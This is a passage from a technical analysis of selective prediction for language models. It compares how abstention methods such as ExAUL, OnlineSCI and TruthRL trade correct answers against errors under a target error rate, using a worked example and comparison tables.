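| Top | 60 | 1.2 | 2.0% | 27.6 | 5.2 |
| Top and middle | 80 | 3.6 | 4.5% | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| All | 100 | 13.6 | 13.6% | 0 | 13.6 |

Answering 80 questions meets the 10% target easily, with 4.5% errors. But answering only the top band has a lower loss, because the middle band's 12% error rate is above 10%. The system would therefore give up 17.6 correct answers to avoid 2.4 mistakes, which the target doesn't require. The 10 correct answers in the bottom band are lost because the score ranks answers imperfectly. A perfect score would meet the target by withholding just 4 answers, all of them wrong.

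Lee and colleagues prove that always abstaining is not optimal under their loss if some threshold meets the target and answers at least one question. If that threshold answers N questions, its total loss is at least N/(1 + λ) lower than that of always abstaining. The proof is correct, and in the example both thresholds that meet the target have a lower loss than always abstaining. However, the proof doesn't show that the threshold with the lowest loss answers as many questions as the target allows. In the example, that threshold answers 60 questions, although the target allows 80.

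The proof also concerns the best threshold in hindsight, which ExAUL has to find. If a threshold only just meets the target, its advantage over always abstaining is at most about √T. With 1,000 thresholds, ExAUL's regret bound is more than ten times that, so in this case the bound doesn't rule out abstaining on nearly every question, however long the stream is.

ExAUL would move towards the stricter threshold slowly. In the three-band example, accepting only the top band would give a total loss about 85 lower after 30,000 questions than also accepting the middle band. At its learning rate, ExAUL would then be only about 3.6 times as likely to draw the stricter threshold as the looser one.

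The experiments are consistent with this effect. In the test on individual claims, the target selective risk was 30%, and ExAUL's was 25.4%. Exponential weights with full feedback had a selective risk of 21.1%. It withheld more claims, about 74%, and lost about 60% of the correct ones, compared with 55% for ExAUL. More feedback should help a method get closer to the minimum of its loss, which would explain why the full-feedback method ended up further below the target. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues don't report the error rate at each score level.

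An operator can make the objective more lenient by lowering λ. With λ = 20, c is 15%, and the best threshold in the example accepts the middle band. But the bound on selective risk then includes an extra 1/λ, or five percentage points, that doesn't shrink over time. Lee and colleagues note that raising λ makes the system more cautious and lets it approach its target faster.

OnlineSCI tends to use its whole error allowance. If selective risk is below the target, it keeps lowering the threshold, so in the example it would also answer about 11 of the 20 questions in the bottom band. It would then give 91 answers with 10% errors. Compared with answering 80, users would get 5.5 more correct answers and 5.5 more wrong ones. The error rate would still meet the target because the very reliable answers in the top band offset the added answers, half of which are wrong.

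### Comparing methods at equal answer rates

A method that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer mistakes, so a lower error rate alone doesn't mean that it is better at choosing which questions to answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that common single-number scores hide this. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a mistake, the hallucination rate counts it as a correct answer, and the difference between the two scores counts it as halfway between a correct answer and a mistake. Withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate.

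They therefore compare methods at the same answer rate. For a threshold that leaves the model's answers unchanged, their decomposition reduces to

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{\mu-(1-r)D}{r}$$

where D is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the table of 100 questions, μ is 20%, r is 70% and D is 16/30, which gives the selective risk of 5.7%. Random withholding would give D = 20% and leave selective risk at 20%. If two methods use the same model and answer the same share of questions, only D can make their error rates differ, and the one with the higher D also withholds fewer correct answers.

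When training has changed the model's answers, the full formula also subtracts the net number of mistakes that training corrected, divided by the number of accepted answers. Zhang and colleagues used this formula to find that TruthRL's advantage came mainly from better answers. The table gives selective risk averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset. R-Tuning and UCPO also train a model to abstain. Each row compares methods at the trained model's answer rates. The last column uses a model trained only to answer correctly, with a threshold on a correctness probe.

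| Method that trains abstention | Its selective risk | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, threshold on a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The threshold on the original model beat two of the three methods, and training for accuracy alone closed the gap with the third, TruthRL. This training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, which lowers the abstention floor. For Llama, it often made the model's own confidence scores less reliable, so the operator had to fit the probe again after training.

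In the test on claims, the online method ExAUL met the target and Exp3-IX, another online method, didn't, but Exp3-IX released 58.5% of the claims, nearly twice as many as ExAUL. Both methods used the same scores and differed mainly in how strict their thresholds were, so the result doesn't show that ExAUL was better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

Averaging a method's abstention rate over only the cases it can handle can also mislead. Kotte's betting test needed the least abstention on the 51 combinations that all three bounds could handle. But when each bound's rate was averaged over all the combinations that bound could handle, the betting test had the highest average, at 11.5%, compared with 10.6% for Bernstein and 7.6% for Hoeffding. Its average was highest only because it also found thresholds for harder combinations.

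### When a stricter target is worth it

The number of correct answers lost to a stricter target depends on which answers the system withholds. Withholding a group of answers with error rate q loses (1 − q)/q correct answers for every mistake it avoids. In the three-band example, that is 1 correct answer per mistake for the bottom band, 7.3 for the middle band and 49 for the top band.

The number of correct answers rejected also rises in jumps as the target error rate falls. If the operator knew these error rates, lowering the target from 10% to 5% would change nothing, because answering the top two bands gives 4.5% errors. Lowering it to 4% would require withholding the middle band, including its 17.6 correct answers. At 1%, the system would have to withhold everything, losing another 58.8 correct answers to avoid 1.2 mistakes.

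Whether the system should give up the middle band depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with how useful a correct answer is. Giving it up avoids 2.4 mistakes but loses 17.6 correct answers. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, avoiding those mistakes is worth 21.6 correct answers, so ExAUL's stricter objective is better. If a mistake does only five times as much harm, avoiding them is worth 12 correct answers, so the system should answer the middle band.

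The harm from rejecting a correct answer also depends on what happens after the system abstains. If an expert takes over, the rejection uses some of the expert's time. If users instead turn to a less reliable source, the rejection may lead to a mistake that isn't included in the system's error rate.

Withholding all of GPT-5.4's tied answers can be sensible, even though it loses 5.8 correct answers for every mistake avoided. A trivia app would probably do better to release them and accept their 14.8% error rate. But if a mistake did ten times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the system should withhold them all until it had a score that could separate the correct answers from the mistakes.
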